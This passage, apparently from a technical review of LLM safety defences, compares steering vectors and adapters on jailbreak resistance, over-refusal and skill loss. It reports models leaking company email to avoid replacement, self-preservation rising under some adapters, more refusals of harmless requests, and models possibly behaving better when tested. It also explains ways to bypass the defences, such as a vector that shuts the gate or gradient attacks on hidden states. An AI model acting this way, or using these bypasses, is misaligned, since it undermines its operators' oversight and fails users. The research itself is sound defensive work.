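The difference gated adapter had the largest average improvement, 3.5 points. The difference LoRA and the refusal direction each improved the average by about 2.4 points, so the LoRA did not outperform the refusal direction on this test as it had in the multi-turn attacks. Neither system prompt had a clear effect. Reasoning stayed unfaithful under nearly every defence, and most of the difference gated adapter's improvement in faithfulness came from one of its three runs.

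Self-preservation got worse with the constitution adapters. All three gated versions raised the score by about 2 points, and the LoRAs raised it by a little over 1. Averaging the six behaviours would have hidden this increase. The corpus was meant to have the opposite effect, since Lowet and Kurzeja had weighted its principles against self-interested behaviour. Subtracting the control adapter returned the score to about its starting value. The stories may give their AI characters enough inner life to encourage talk of self-preservation, but the audit does not test that explanation.

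The evaluation uses only ten scenarios per behaviour, and many individual scores have margins of 1 to 2 points. The judge is also the model that wrote the training documents, so it might favour replies in its own style. This is less of a concern because the control adapters, which were trained on documents by the same model, improved the average by only 0.1 points in the gated form and 0.7 in the LoRA form. A judge from another developer would still be a useful check. Tests in more realistic settings would also help, since a model may behave better when it detects an evaluation.

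### The email-leaking test

Lowet and Kurzeja also put the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced or restricted. The scenarios varied in whether the model had an explicit goal and whether it faced a threat, and the researchers sampled each one ten times. A response counted as a leak only if Claude Sonnet 5 judged it harmful and the model had forwarded the information to an outside address with a tool call.

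That rule stops the judge from counting mere talk as a leak, but it creates a confound because a model that can no longer use its tools cannot leak. The table therefore shows leaking alongside scores on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, or makes no call when none is needed. Where there were several seeds, the figures are averages.

| Defence | Responses that leaked | BFCL score |
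|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 78.3% |
| Safety prompt | 41.0% | 76.9% |
| Constitution prompt | 20.6% | 71.6% |
| Refusal direction | 8.0% | 77.4% |
| Control gated adapter | 15.2% | 44.9% |
| Control LoRA | 41.4% | 68.5% |
| Constitution gated adapter | 1.5% | 49.7% |
| Constitution LoRA | 1.6% | 60.8% |
| Difference gated adapter | 2.5% | 65.2% |
| Difference LoRA | 2.8% | 64.0% |

The confound affected the control gated adapter, which cut leaking by 19 to 28 points even though its training documents contained nothing about values. It also lost 33 points on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, which suggests that the model often failed to send the email rather than refusing to.

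A simple calculation indicates how much of each reduction broken tool calls could explain. Assume that damage to tool use reduces leaks in the same proportion as it reduces the BFCL score. For the control gated adapter, leaking would then fall to

$$39.3\% \times \frac{44.9}{78.3} \approx 22.5\%.$$

This accounts for about 17 of the 24 points by which leaking fell. For the difference gated adapter, the same calculation predicts 32.7%, far above the observed 2.5%. For the difference LoRA, it predicts 32.1%, against an observed 2.8%.

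Other results in the table also suggest that broken tool calls are not the main reason for the difference adapters' success. The control LoRA lost 10 points on BFCL and leaked as often as the undefended model. The refusal direction cut leaking to 8% with almost no damage to tool use. The third difference gated adapter had the smallest tool-use loss of the three, 7 points, and the lowest leaking rate, below 1%.

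The calculation is only a rough guide, because BFCL uses single requests and the email test uses a longer scenario. All three control gated adapters lost exactly 33.4 points, so they may all fail on the same kinds of call. If forwarding an email is one of those kinds, damage to tool calling could explain the whole reduction for that adapter. A better test would give the model a legitimate email to forward in the same scenario and count leaks only in runs where it succeeded. The judge could also record attempted leaks that failed because the call was malformed.

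The problem was more extreme with Llama. With the difference gated adapter, it produced such degenerate text in the email scenarios that Lowet and Kurzeja left out its average. Counting only leaks might have made this look like excellent behaviour.

### Why results from different studies cannot be ranked

The other main studies used different models, requests, judges and competitors.

| Study | Models | Harm test | What the judge counts | Main comparisons |
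|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Qwen3.5-4B and three other families | Held-out goals under eight attacks | Usable harm (Claude Haiku 4.5) | System prompts, refusal direction, control adapters |
| Hegazy and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B, Mistral-7B | ToxicChat, public jailbreaks, AdvBench | Refusals (phrases, then GPT-4o) | CAST and two methods for truthfulness |
| *CLEAR* | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5 | HarmBench, single-turn | Harmful replies (HarmBench classifier) | Full fine-tuning, always-on LoRA |
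| Sheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Seven kinds of jailbreak | Refusals (GPT-4o) | Other steering methods |
| Tran and colleagues | Four models from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Held-out goals under nine jailbreaks and an adaptive attack | Successful attacks | Fixed steering, SaP |

A model's refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor give usable harmful instructions. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, answers 25 vaguely and gives usable instructions for 15. Counting refusals gives a defence rate of 60%, while counting usable instructions in the same replies gives an attack success rate of 15%, or a defence rate of 85%.

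The difficulty of the attack has a similar effect. *CLEAR*'s main result, a 0.5% attack success rate, comes from single-turn requests that the undefended Llama model answered harmfully 32% of the time. The difference LoRA's 75% attack success rate comes from a conversational attack that almost always succeeded against the undefended Qwen model. Nobody has tested *CLEAR* on that attack, so its lower rate is not evidence that it is the better defence.

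Very small differences within one study can also be meaningless. *CLEAR*'s rates rise in steps of 0.25 points, which is consistent with a test of 400 requests. If so, its 0.50% rate represents two harmful replies, compared with none for the always-on LoRA. A method with a true rate of up to about 0.75% could plausibly produce none in 400, so this result does not show that the two methods differ. *CLEAR* also reports the median of three runs, so a single bad run would not be visible.

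The choice of baselines matters as much as the choice of benchmark. Two of the three baselines in Hegazy and colleagues' main comparison were designed to make answers more truthful. The comparison omits a well-calibrated refusal direction and a good safety prompt, which would be harder to beat at refusing harmful requests.

The same method can do well in one study and poorly in another. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen2.5-7B in Sheng and colleagues' own tests, but *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports its weakest results on that model. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested AlphaSteer, and report that more elaborate methods of this kind did not consistently improve on a plain refusal direction. The other teams may have tuned AlphaSteer less carefully than its inventors did, or the original results may depend on the prompts and settings used. Either way, a developer choosing between methods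 has to test them on the same model, with the same goals, attacks and judge.

### Evidence from live products

No developer appears to have publicly described using activation steering as a safeguard in a live product. The closest practice is detection with hidden-state classifiers. Tran and colleagues cite promising results from these classifiers in production-grade settings, but they only detect and block unsafe output. Lowet and Kurzeja note that it has been hard to build robust safeguards that redirect the model and let the conversation continue. They propose that future systems raise $\alpha$ when a session looks suspicious.

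Developers use steering to study their models. In the system card for its Mythos model, for example, Anthropic reports that amplifying vectors for negative emotions reduced destructive tool calls. The experiment was part of a safety evaluation and does not imply that customers receive a steered model.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to a product feature. It demonstrates Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built around concepts people can inspect. A developer identifies the concepts behind a harmful reply, then suppresses them during generation, in one example to stop the model from giving instructions for explosive devices. The demonstration appears on the company's own blog and uses a model designed for the purpose. It includes no attack success rates from real users and does not show whether the approach would work on an ordinary frozen model.

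## Measuring the cost in helpfulness and skill

Of the defences that Lowet and Kurzeja tested on Qwen3.5-4B, the difference LoRA gave the best average protection against gradually escalating conversations, but the model lost the ability to solve nearly half of the programming tasks it could solve before. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only four points with the same adapter, so how much a defence appears to harm a model's abilities depends largely on the choice of tests.

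### How steering does damage

A hidden state carries much more than the property a developer wants to change. Take the toy state $h=(2,1)$ and the direction $v=(0.6,0.8)$ again, and suppose a later layer uses the first coordinate to track which programming language the user asked for. Steering with $\alpha=1.5$ moves that coordinate from 2.0 to 2.9, even though the developer didn't intend to change the language. In general, adding $\alpha v$ changes the projection on any unit vector $u$ by $\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$, so only projections on directions perpendicular to $v$ stay the same.

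Steering along $v$ can also weaken the influence of components at right angles to $v$, even though it doesn't change their size. Transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention block and feed-forward network, so a large addition shrinks everything else. The component of $(2,1)$ at right angles to $v$ has size 1.0, which is 45% of the hidden state's length. At $\alpha=10$ the state becomes $(8,9)$, with a length of about 12. The same component is now only 8% of the length, so the next layer receives a much weaker version of it.

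Strong steering can also move hidden states outside the range on which the later layers were trained. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that usable hidden states lie on or near a curved surface, a *manifold*, and that skill declines as steering pushes them off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support for this assumption, from experiments with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line from one answer to another took the model's outputs far from their usual range, while following a fitted curve gave smooth transitions between neighbouring days. If the hidden states for the weekdays lay on a circle, a straight path between two of them would cut across the middle, where no weekday's hidden state lies.

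A model can lose coherence quickly as steering strength increases. In one experiment from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent replies to all 313 prompts at strength 1, to 63 at strength 3 and to 4 at strength 5. The steering vectors were meant to make the model harmful, and they acted on sixteen layers, so these thresholds don't carry over to a defence. But incoherent text is rarely usable for harm, so a model that no longer writes coherently can look safe if it is tested only for harm.

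Steering towards refusal may also make the model decline harmless tasks it can still do. A coding benchmark counts these refusals as failures, just as it does incorrect code.

### What the difference adapters cost

Lowet and Kurzeja measured unnecessary refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless questions and on OR-Bench-Hard's 1,319 harmless requests, which leading models often refuse. They tested knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with 200 GSM8K problems, and tool calling with BFCL. For programming they used BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks count as solved only if the code passes every unit test. The table shows the resulting scores at $\alpha=1$, calculated from their reported changes, with one row for each training run.

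| Defence | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | MMLU | GSM8K | BigCodeBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 76.4% | 73.8% | 96.2% | 45.8% | 78.3% |
| Difference gated, run 1 | 16.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 90.7% | 39.5% | 59.9% |
| Difference gated, run 2 | 24.7% | 84.9% | 71.4% | 90.0% | 35.4% | 64.5% |
| Difference gated, run 3 | 36.5% | 95.2% | 70.4% | 94.1% | 39.4% | 71.1% |
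| Difference LoRA, run 1 | 21.2% | 83.0% | 69.6% | 93.4% | 24.0% | 60.8% |
| Difference LoRA, run 2 | 12.1% | 81.4% | 69.8% | 93.2% | 27.2% | 70.6% |
| Difference LoRA, run 3 | 39.6% | 89.2% | 69.4% | 95.4% | 23.9% | 60.7% |

Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusals increased by 10 to 18 points, which they call comparable to the increase from refusal steering. That fits the average over the two sets of harmless requests, which is about 14 points for both the gated adapters and the LoRAs. On XSTest alone, however, the gated adapters added 21 points on average and the LoRAs 19, while the refusal direction added 10. The average over both sets is lower because the undefended model already refused 76% of the requests in the other set, OR-Bench-Hard, which left little room for an increase. The third gated adapter answered fewer than 5% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

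The paper describes the cost in refusals, coding and tool calling as "moderate". That is hard to defend for the LoRA's effect on coding. The LoRA lowered the coding score by an average of 20.8 points from 45.8, a loss of 45% of the tasks the model used to solve. All three runs lost between 18 and 22 points, so one unlucky seed doesn't explain the drop. The LoRA also lowered the tool-calling score by 14.3 points from 78.3. "Moderate" better describes the gated form's 7.7-point loss on coding, but the gated form lost an average of 13.1 points on tool calling, almost as much as the LoRA.

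A model can become more cautious without losing this much skill. The refusal direction lowered the coding score by 1.9 points and the tool-calling score by 0.9, both within the margin of error. With the second difference LoRA, the model refused fewer XSTest questions than with the refusal direction (12.1% against 15.1%), but its coding score fell by 18.6 points.

The adapters trained on a single corpus hint at where the losses come from. On tool calling, the gated constitution adapter lost 29 points and the gated control adapter lost 33, but their difference lost only 13. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the style the two corpora share. On coding, the constitution LoRA lost 24 points, the control LoRA lost 7, and their difference lost 21. Subtraction helped very little there, so something specific to the constitution corpus appears to interfere with programming.

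Lowet and Kurzeja do not say how many of the coding failures were refusals and how many were faulty programs. They note only that the transferred LoRAs attempted the tasks more often than those trained directly on the instruct model. A developer should count refusals and faulty programs separately, because a gate that recognises programming requests could prevent the refusals, whereas faulty code suggests that the adapter disturbs hidden states the model needs to write code.

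A missing result can also indicate a loss of helpfulness or skill. With the gated constitution adapter, Nemotron kept reasoning about GSM8K problems until it hit the limit on reply length, so the comparison between model families has no mathematics score for that adapter.

### Why MMLU hardly registers the loss

The difference LoRA lowered the MMLU score by 4.2 points. In Lowet and Kurzeja's set-up, the model processes a multiple-choice question and the software checks which of the four answer letters has the highest probability. The model writes nothing, so the score does not measure refusals, malformed function calls or programs that go wrong partway through.

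Small errors also add up in long outputs. Suppose a program requires 50 correct decisions, and the model makes each correctly 98.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes

$$0.985^{50} \approx 47\%$$

of its programs. If steering lowers the accuracy of each decision to 97.5%, the share falls to 28%. A test with one decision per question would show a loss of one point, and a coding test would show a loss of 19.

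Length does not fully explain this, because GSM8K also requires several steps and the LoRA lowered the model's score there by only 2.2 points. The model could reason before answering those problems, which may have let it correct mistakes. The test was also small, with margins of error of about 4 points on most runs.

MMLU is sometimes more sensitive than other tests. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, a sharper drop than on two tests of conversational quality. The score fell because the method also steered neutral text that needed no correction. *CLEAR* also lost more on MMLU than on GSM8K. Nobody can tell in advance which skill will suffer, so the tests have to cover the work that users give the model.

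### Sweeping the steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers mostly set $\alpha$ by trial and error. A sweep, which tests the same adapter at several strengths, is more systematic. Lowet and Kurzeja ran their difference adapters at 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25, and the refusal direction at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. At each strength they measured defence against single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and compliance with the two sets of harmless requests.

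Plotting defence against compliance gives a curve for each adapter and a single point for a system prompt. Raising $\alpha$ generally moves an adapter towards more defence and less compliance. The undefended model answers 59% of the harmless requests, averaged over the two sets, and withstands 3% of the multi-turn attacks. With the difference LoRA at $\alpha=1$, it answers 46% and withstands 33%. An adapter whose curve lies above another's at every level of compliance gives more protection for the same number of refusals of harmless requests.

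By this standard, the difference LoRA beat the refusal direction against multi-turn attacks at every strength tested. But the sweep covers only compliance and defence, not coding. At $\alpha=1$ the difference gated adapter also averages 46% compliance and 33% defence, so it nearly overlaps with the difference LoRA on the plot, although the LoRA loses nearly three times as many coding points. The gated adapter is clearly the better choice for a programming assistant. The refusal direction could also be reasonable for that use, despite its much weaker defence, because it leaves coding almost intact.

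Averaging over seeds also hides differences in how much helpfulness and skill each adapter loses. The first two difference LoRAs reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 24 and 25 points, but the first refused 21% of XSTest questions and the second 12%. The second also lost less than half as much on tool calling as the first. The useful curve is therefore the one for the adapter the operator will deploy.

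### From a refusal budget to a setting

An operator can start with how many unnecessary refusals users will tolerate. XSTest consists entirely of awkward questions, so its refusal rate has to be scaled down for ordinary traffic. If 2% of harmless requests resemble XSTest questions, a 19-point rise in XSTest refusals means refusing about another 0.4% of all harmless requests, or 4,000 in a million. The 2% is an invented figure, and an operator would have to estimate the real share from logs.

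Suppose the limit is a 10% refusal rate on such questions, and a sweep with 250 of them gives these results:

| $\alpha$ | Refused | Measured rate | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 1.0 | 24 | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| 1.25 | 45 | 18.0% | 23.2% |

The measured rate at $\alpha=1$ is within the limit, but the true rate could easily be above it, so 0.75 is the cautious choice. None of the six difference adapters from the Qwen experiments would meet a 10% limit at $\alpha=1$, since the lowest refusal rate among them was 12.1%.

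The operator then needs a separate limit for skills. If that limit is a 10-point drop in the coding score, the second difference LoRA fails at $\alpha=1$ despite its low refusal rate. Two of the gated adapters pass, but they refuse 16% and 37% of XSTest questions, so they would have to run at a lower strength. Lowet and Kurzeja did not include skills in their sweep, so an operator would have to measure how quickly the coding score recovers as $\alpha$ falls.

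Once the setting is fixed, it needs a final test on fresh prompts. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) does this, checking control, preserved skills and robustness at one setting without retuning for each scenario.

Raising $\alpha$ only in suspicious sessions greatly reduces the average performance loss. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and the adapter is off in all others, the LoRA's loss of 20.8 coding points averages out to 0.2 points. Users in the flagged sessions still see the full loss, and some may be flagged repeatedly because of the subject they work on.

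### OPIUM: changing the vector instead of its strength

Lowering $\alpha$ gives up protection to recover helpfulness. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to improve the trade-off by computing a new vector. They start from a refusal vector $r$ and search for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$\|z^{v}(x_{\text{harmful}})-z^{r}(x_{\text{harmful}})\|^2+\lambda\,\|z^{v}(x_{\text{harmless}})-z^{0}(x_{\text{harmless}})\|^2 .$$

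Here $z^{v}(x)$ is the last prompt token's hidden state at a chosen layer when the model adds $v$ at an earlier layer, and $z^0$ is the same hidden state without steering. The new vector should have the same effect as $r$ on harmful prompts and no effect on harmless ones.

The comparison has to take place at a later layer. At the layer where steering happens, every hidden state moves by $\alpha v$, and the loss reduces to

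$$\alpha^2\big(\|v-r\|^2+\lambda\|v\|^2\big).$$

The objective is minimized at $v=r/(1+\lambda)$, a weaker refusal vector, and rescaling it to the length of $r$ gives $r$ again. Any improvement must therefore come from the layers in between, which can respond differently to the same added vector on different prompts.

Aravindan and colleagues tested the result on 318 harmless requests and 320 direct harmful ones:

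| Model | Vector | Harmless requests fully answered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| | refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| | OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| | refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| | OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, the refusal vector had reduced attack success by 18 points. OPIUM restored helpfulness completely but reversed 13 points of that reduction. On Llama, it reversed half of the reduction and raised helpfulness by two points, which is well within the margin of error.

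The over-refusal test does not include the original refusal vector at a lower strength, which would be the natural comparison for OPIUM. If helpfulness and attack success change in proportion as $\alpha$ falls, a refusal vector weakened to match OPIUM's attack success rate would let Qwen answer roughly 51% of the harmless requests, ten percentage points fewer than with OPIUM. Llama would answer about 41%, the same as with OPIUM. OPIUM therefore seems to have found a better vector for Qwen, but on Llama it may have done no better than lowering $\alpha$ would.

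OPIUM did better on the reverse problem, where a vector added for another purpose weakens safety. On Qwen, a vector meant to make the model accept human correction raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. The re-optimised vector lowered attack success to below 28.7% and kept its intended effect. Aravindan and colleagues have to repeat the optimisation for every new vector and have no principled way to choose the later layer. Unlike AlphaSteer, a single vector also cannot adapt its push to each prompt.

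### Side effects on other behaviour

Lowet and Kurzeja cite two papers from 2024 on problems with fixed steering vectors. Tan and colleagues found that the vectors work unreliably across inputs, and Stickland and colleagues found that they weaken unrelated skills. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have since measured such side effects on many behaviours at once.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to remove refusals, reduce invented facts or reduce bias, then tested them on 18 datasets. They summarise the unintended changes as

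$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d}\big(y'_d-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, the result is 10, twice the ordinary average.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% by this measure, while social behaviours such as flattery worsened by up to 76%. Steering against invented facts also shifted political opinions, to the left in one model and to the right in another. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had shown that it leads to blanket refusals. Their results are only indirect evidence about defences, but they show that steering can greatly change how a model behaves towards users while barely changing its reasoning scores.

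In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model score all replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made replies either longer and more thorough or shorter and plainer. A defence could therefore make ordinary answers terser without lowering any test score.

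Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict both results.

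A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict its effect on refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues had earlier found that this similarity predicts how much a vector weakens safety. The two studies used different behaviours and measured safety differently, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, even a vector at a right angle to the refusal direction needs safety testing.

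*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, steering towards 500 concepts and measuring language quality, skills and safety. Heyman and Vandeputte's gated adapter, applied at all layers, raised the concept score by 1.2 to 1.3 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.11 to 0.12 on eleven other measures. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. Methods trained by gradient descent generally did better than vectors computed from averages.

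This result doesn't settle which defence to use, because a prompt's small side effects are only an advantage where the prompt works. Lowet and Kurzeja's safety prompt also had small side effects, raising XSTest refusals by 5 points and lowering each skill score by no more than 1.4, but it gave almost no protection against multi-turn attacks.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the concepts usually transferred to these languages, but the side effects grew. For 11 of 13 methods, the replies lost more relevance to the user's request than in English. An over-refusal budget based on English prompts may therefore be too optimistic for other languages.

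### Penalising divergence from the unsteered model

A developer can also limit side effects by measuring how far steering changes the model's predictions on harmless text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token $s$. If the unsteered model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. At 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.12.

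Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and steering strength whose average divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1. Removing this filter made steering more effective at suppressing refusals and invented facts, but often more than doubled the side effects. Using a gate to choose which prompts to steer reversed much of this increase, except in steering against bias, where the gate selected too many ordinary prompts.

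Lowet and Kurzeja used the same limit of 0.1 when they selected their refusal direction, which may partly explain why it did so little damage to skills. The loss for their trained adapters has no such term, so it doesn't discourage changes to how the model writes code.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, build a narrower penalty into the optimisation. Their method, CAST (unrelated to conditional activation steering), repairs steering vectors that were made for other purposes and weaken safety as a side effect. It aims to restore refusals of harmful requests by learning one direction to remove from the vector. Two constraints limit how much this changes the vector's intended effect and how much it increases refusals of harmless requests.

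Li and Kasneci's second constraint uses only the KL divergence terms for words typical of refusals, with $p$ as the steered model and $q$ as the unsteered one. If the probability of such a word rises from 0.05 to 0.20 on a harmless prompt, its term is $0.20\log(0.20/0.05)\approx 0.28$. If it falls to 0.02, the term is slightly negative. They set the tolerance to zero, so the optimisation penalises any average increase.

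On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vectors raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the ordinary refusal direction from them reduced the rate only to 33.6%, while the repaired vectors brought it down to 15.7%, well below the unsteered rate. The repaired vectors evidently make the model more cautious than it was originally, so the limit on refusals of harmless requests becomes more important. Li and Kasneci report that the vectors had minimal effect on such refusals.

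Training a defence adapter could include a similar constraint, but this would not protect coding ability. The constraint covers only refusal words, and Li and Kasneci compare only the first four tokens of replies to safety-related prompts. An adapter could leave those tokens unchanged, break a program 200 tokens later, and incur no penalty. For a coding assistant, the penalty would have to apply to all next-token probabilities throughout complete programs and tool calls.

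## Testing whether the protection can be bypassed

An attack success rate applies only to the kind of attacker tested. Someone with more knowledge, patience or access may still get harmful answers from the same model, so a claim of robustness needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

### Four kinds of attacker

The attacker with the least access is a user who sends requests and sees only the replies. After a refusal, this user can reword the request and try again, but has to guess why the model refused. A more persistent user builds each message on the model's earlier answers over a whole conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja tested both kinds of attack, using an attacker model in place of a person wherever the attack had to respond to the model's replies. Skilled people may do better than an attacker model. Lowet and Kurzeja cite a 2024 study in which people used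 multi-turn conversations to defeat several defences whose reported rates of successful automated single-turn attacks were close to zero.

An attacker who can compute gradients through the model and the adapter can use them to search for a prompt, or a small change to the hidden states, that makes a harmful reply likely despite the defence. This attacker has to guess much less than one without gradients. Anyone who has the model's files can run the model without the adapter.

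The table shows the most capable attacker in each of the main defence studies.

| Study | Most capable attacker tested |
|---|---|
| Hegazy and colleagues | User who sends fixed harmful prompts |
| Krishna and colleagues | User who sends fixed harmful prompts |
| Sheng and colleagues | User who sends prompts from seven known kinds of jailbreak |
| Chen and colleagues | User who sends single-turn prompts from six known attacks |
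| Tran and colleagues | User who searches for prompts that work against the defended model |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | User who adapts over many turns |
| *CLEAR* | Someone who can compute gradients and alter hidden states, in one exploratory test |

Lowet and Kurzeja did not test any attacks optimised against their adapters. They designed the adapters for an operator who runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot access the adapter's parameters. That scope is reasonable, but keeping the parameters private may offer little secrecy. They plan to publish their code and training documents. Their gated adapters also learned much more similar directions across random seeds than across the two corpora, so an outsider with those documents could probably train a close copy. A gradient-based test would therefore be informative even for a model behind an API.

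Using a gradient-based jailbreak method isn't enough by itself to test whether the protection can be bypassed. If researchers optimize the prompts on the undefended model and then replay them against the defended one, the prompts haven't been optimized to get past the adapter.

### Removing the adapter

Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, because the adapter leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. No experiment is needed to show that this bypasses the protection. Merging a LoRA into the weights makes the adapter harder to separate, but this hardly helps with the open models in these studies, because anyone can download the original version. An adapter can therefore protect a model only when it is hosted, since people who download a published model can run it without the adapter.

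An adapter is easy to transfer and adjust because it is separate from the model. For the same reason, an operator can lose the defence by accident, for example if a server starts without the adapter or with $\alpha$ set to zero.

A loading error could be worse with a difference adapter. If only the control half loads, the model runs with the control adapter in reverse, which Lowet and Kurzeja found less safe than no adapter. Operators can catch such errors by sending a few requests with known outcomes to every running copy of the model.

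### Where the protection can fail

The simplest failure is a gate that misses a harmful input. *CLEAR* acknowledges that harmful prompts with low gate values can bypass its adapter. On a model from the Alpaca family, the method cut successful attacks on HarmBench from 22.5% to 0.5%, but the model refused only 46% of the harmful questions in XSTest. Some of the other replies may have been safe, since the scoring counts a reply as a refusal only if it opens with a standard refusal phrase. Even so, the near-perfect result on HarmBench didn't carry over to XSTest. Publishing the gate value for each failure would show whether the gate missed the prompt or the adapter failed to change the reply.

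Any method that fixes the adapter's strength before the reply begins, as *CLEAR* does, can also miss harm that emerges later. Recomputing *CLEAR*'s gate value at each turn of a conversation would help, but the gate relies on an average over the prompt, and a harmful 40-token message at the end of a 2,000-token conversation makes up only 2% of that average. The message's real effect may be larger or smaller, because its hidden states also carry information about the earlier text. An operator should check the gate on conversations as long as those of real users.

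Sometimes the hidden state lies in a region where the adapter was never trained, but the adapter can still work there. Lowet and Kurzeja trained their adapters on stories and advice, which are very different from jailbreaks, and the adapters still stopped many jailbreaks. However, good results on one kind of unfamiliar input are weak evidence that an adapter will work on another. One of the same adapters made Llama produce degenerate text when handling email.

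Another modification to the model can also cancel the adapter's effect. Take the toy gated adapter again, with gate $w=(1,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$, direction $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\alpha=2$. The harmful request at $(2,1)$ opens the gate by 0.5, which raises its projection on $v$ from 2.0 to 3.0, above the refusal threshold of 2.5. Suppose a developer now adds a second vector, $(-0.4, 0.3)$, to make replies shorter. The hidden state becomes $(1.6, 1.3)$, and the gate computes

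$$1.6 - 1.3 - 0.5 = -0.2,$$

so it stays shut and the model answers. The second vector is at right angles to $v$ and leaves the projection at exactly 2.0. It disables the defence without pushing against refusal at all.

### CLEAR's test with altered hidden states

*CLEAR* is the only one of these defence studies to test a direct attack on hidden states. For 100 harmful requests, the researchers used gradients to find small changes to the hidden states that would make Gemma-2-2B begin a compliant answer. They applied the changes at three depths and compared *CLEAR* with the two ungated methods from its main experiments. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

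| Where the hidden states changed | *CLEAR* | LoRA without a gate | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.0% | 54% | 47% |
| Middle layer | 7.1% | 48% | 35% |
| Final layer | 18.4% | 31% | 22% |

The advantage is large at the embeddings and shrinks with depth, and at the final layer the difference from full fine-tuning is well within the margin of error. This makes sense because a change at the final layer comes after almost all the layers in which the LoRA acts. The figures of 7.1% and 18.4% match 7 and 18 successes out of 98, so two of the 100 requests may be missing from those results.

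The gate and the LoRA did not produce these results alone. During the test, the researchers added another defence that moves hidden states back towards those of harmless prompts. They computed the average harmless state $\mu$ and the 128 directions along which harmless states vary most, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. The defence then applies

$$h_\parallel = \mu + VV^\top(h-\mu), \qquad h' = h_\parallel + \gamma\,(h-h_\parallel).$$

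Here $h_\parallel$ is the part of the hidden state that lies within the range of harmless prompts, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the rest that remains. With $\mu=(0,0)$ and a single direction $(1,0)$, the state $(2,1)$ has $h_\parallel=(2,0)$. The state becomes $(2,0.05)$ at $\gamma=0.05$ and $(2,0.8)$ at $\gamma=0.8$. $\gamma$ decreases as the gate value increases.

This projection could account for much of the robustness. Hidden states in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so a random change has on average only $128/2{,}304$, or 5.6%, of its squared length within the 128 directions, and the projection shrinks the rest. It will probably remove much of an optimised change too, unless the attacker's search takes the projection into account. *CLEAR*'s main text describes projecting every altered hidden state, but its appendix ties the strength of the projection to the gate. The other two methods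 don't have a gate, so it is unclear whether the projection helped them to a similar degree. Testing the projection alone, and *CLEAR* without it, would separate the effects.

The projection may also have a cost. By the published formula, a prompt with the average gate value of the harmless examples gets

$$\gamma = 0.80 - \frac{0.75}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.66,$$

so an ordinary harmless prompt loses about a third of whatever lies outside the 128 directions. *CLEAR* describes the projection only for this test, so its good scores in mathematics probably don't include the cost.

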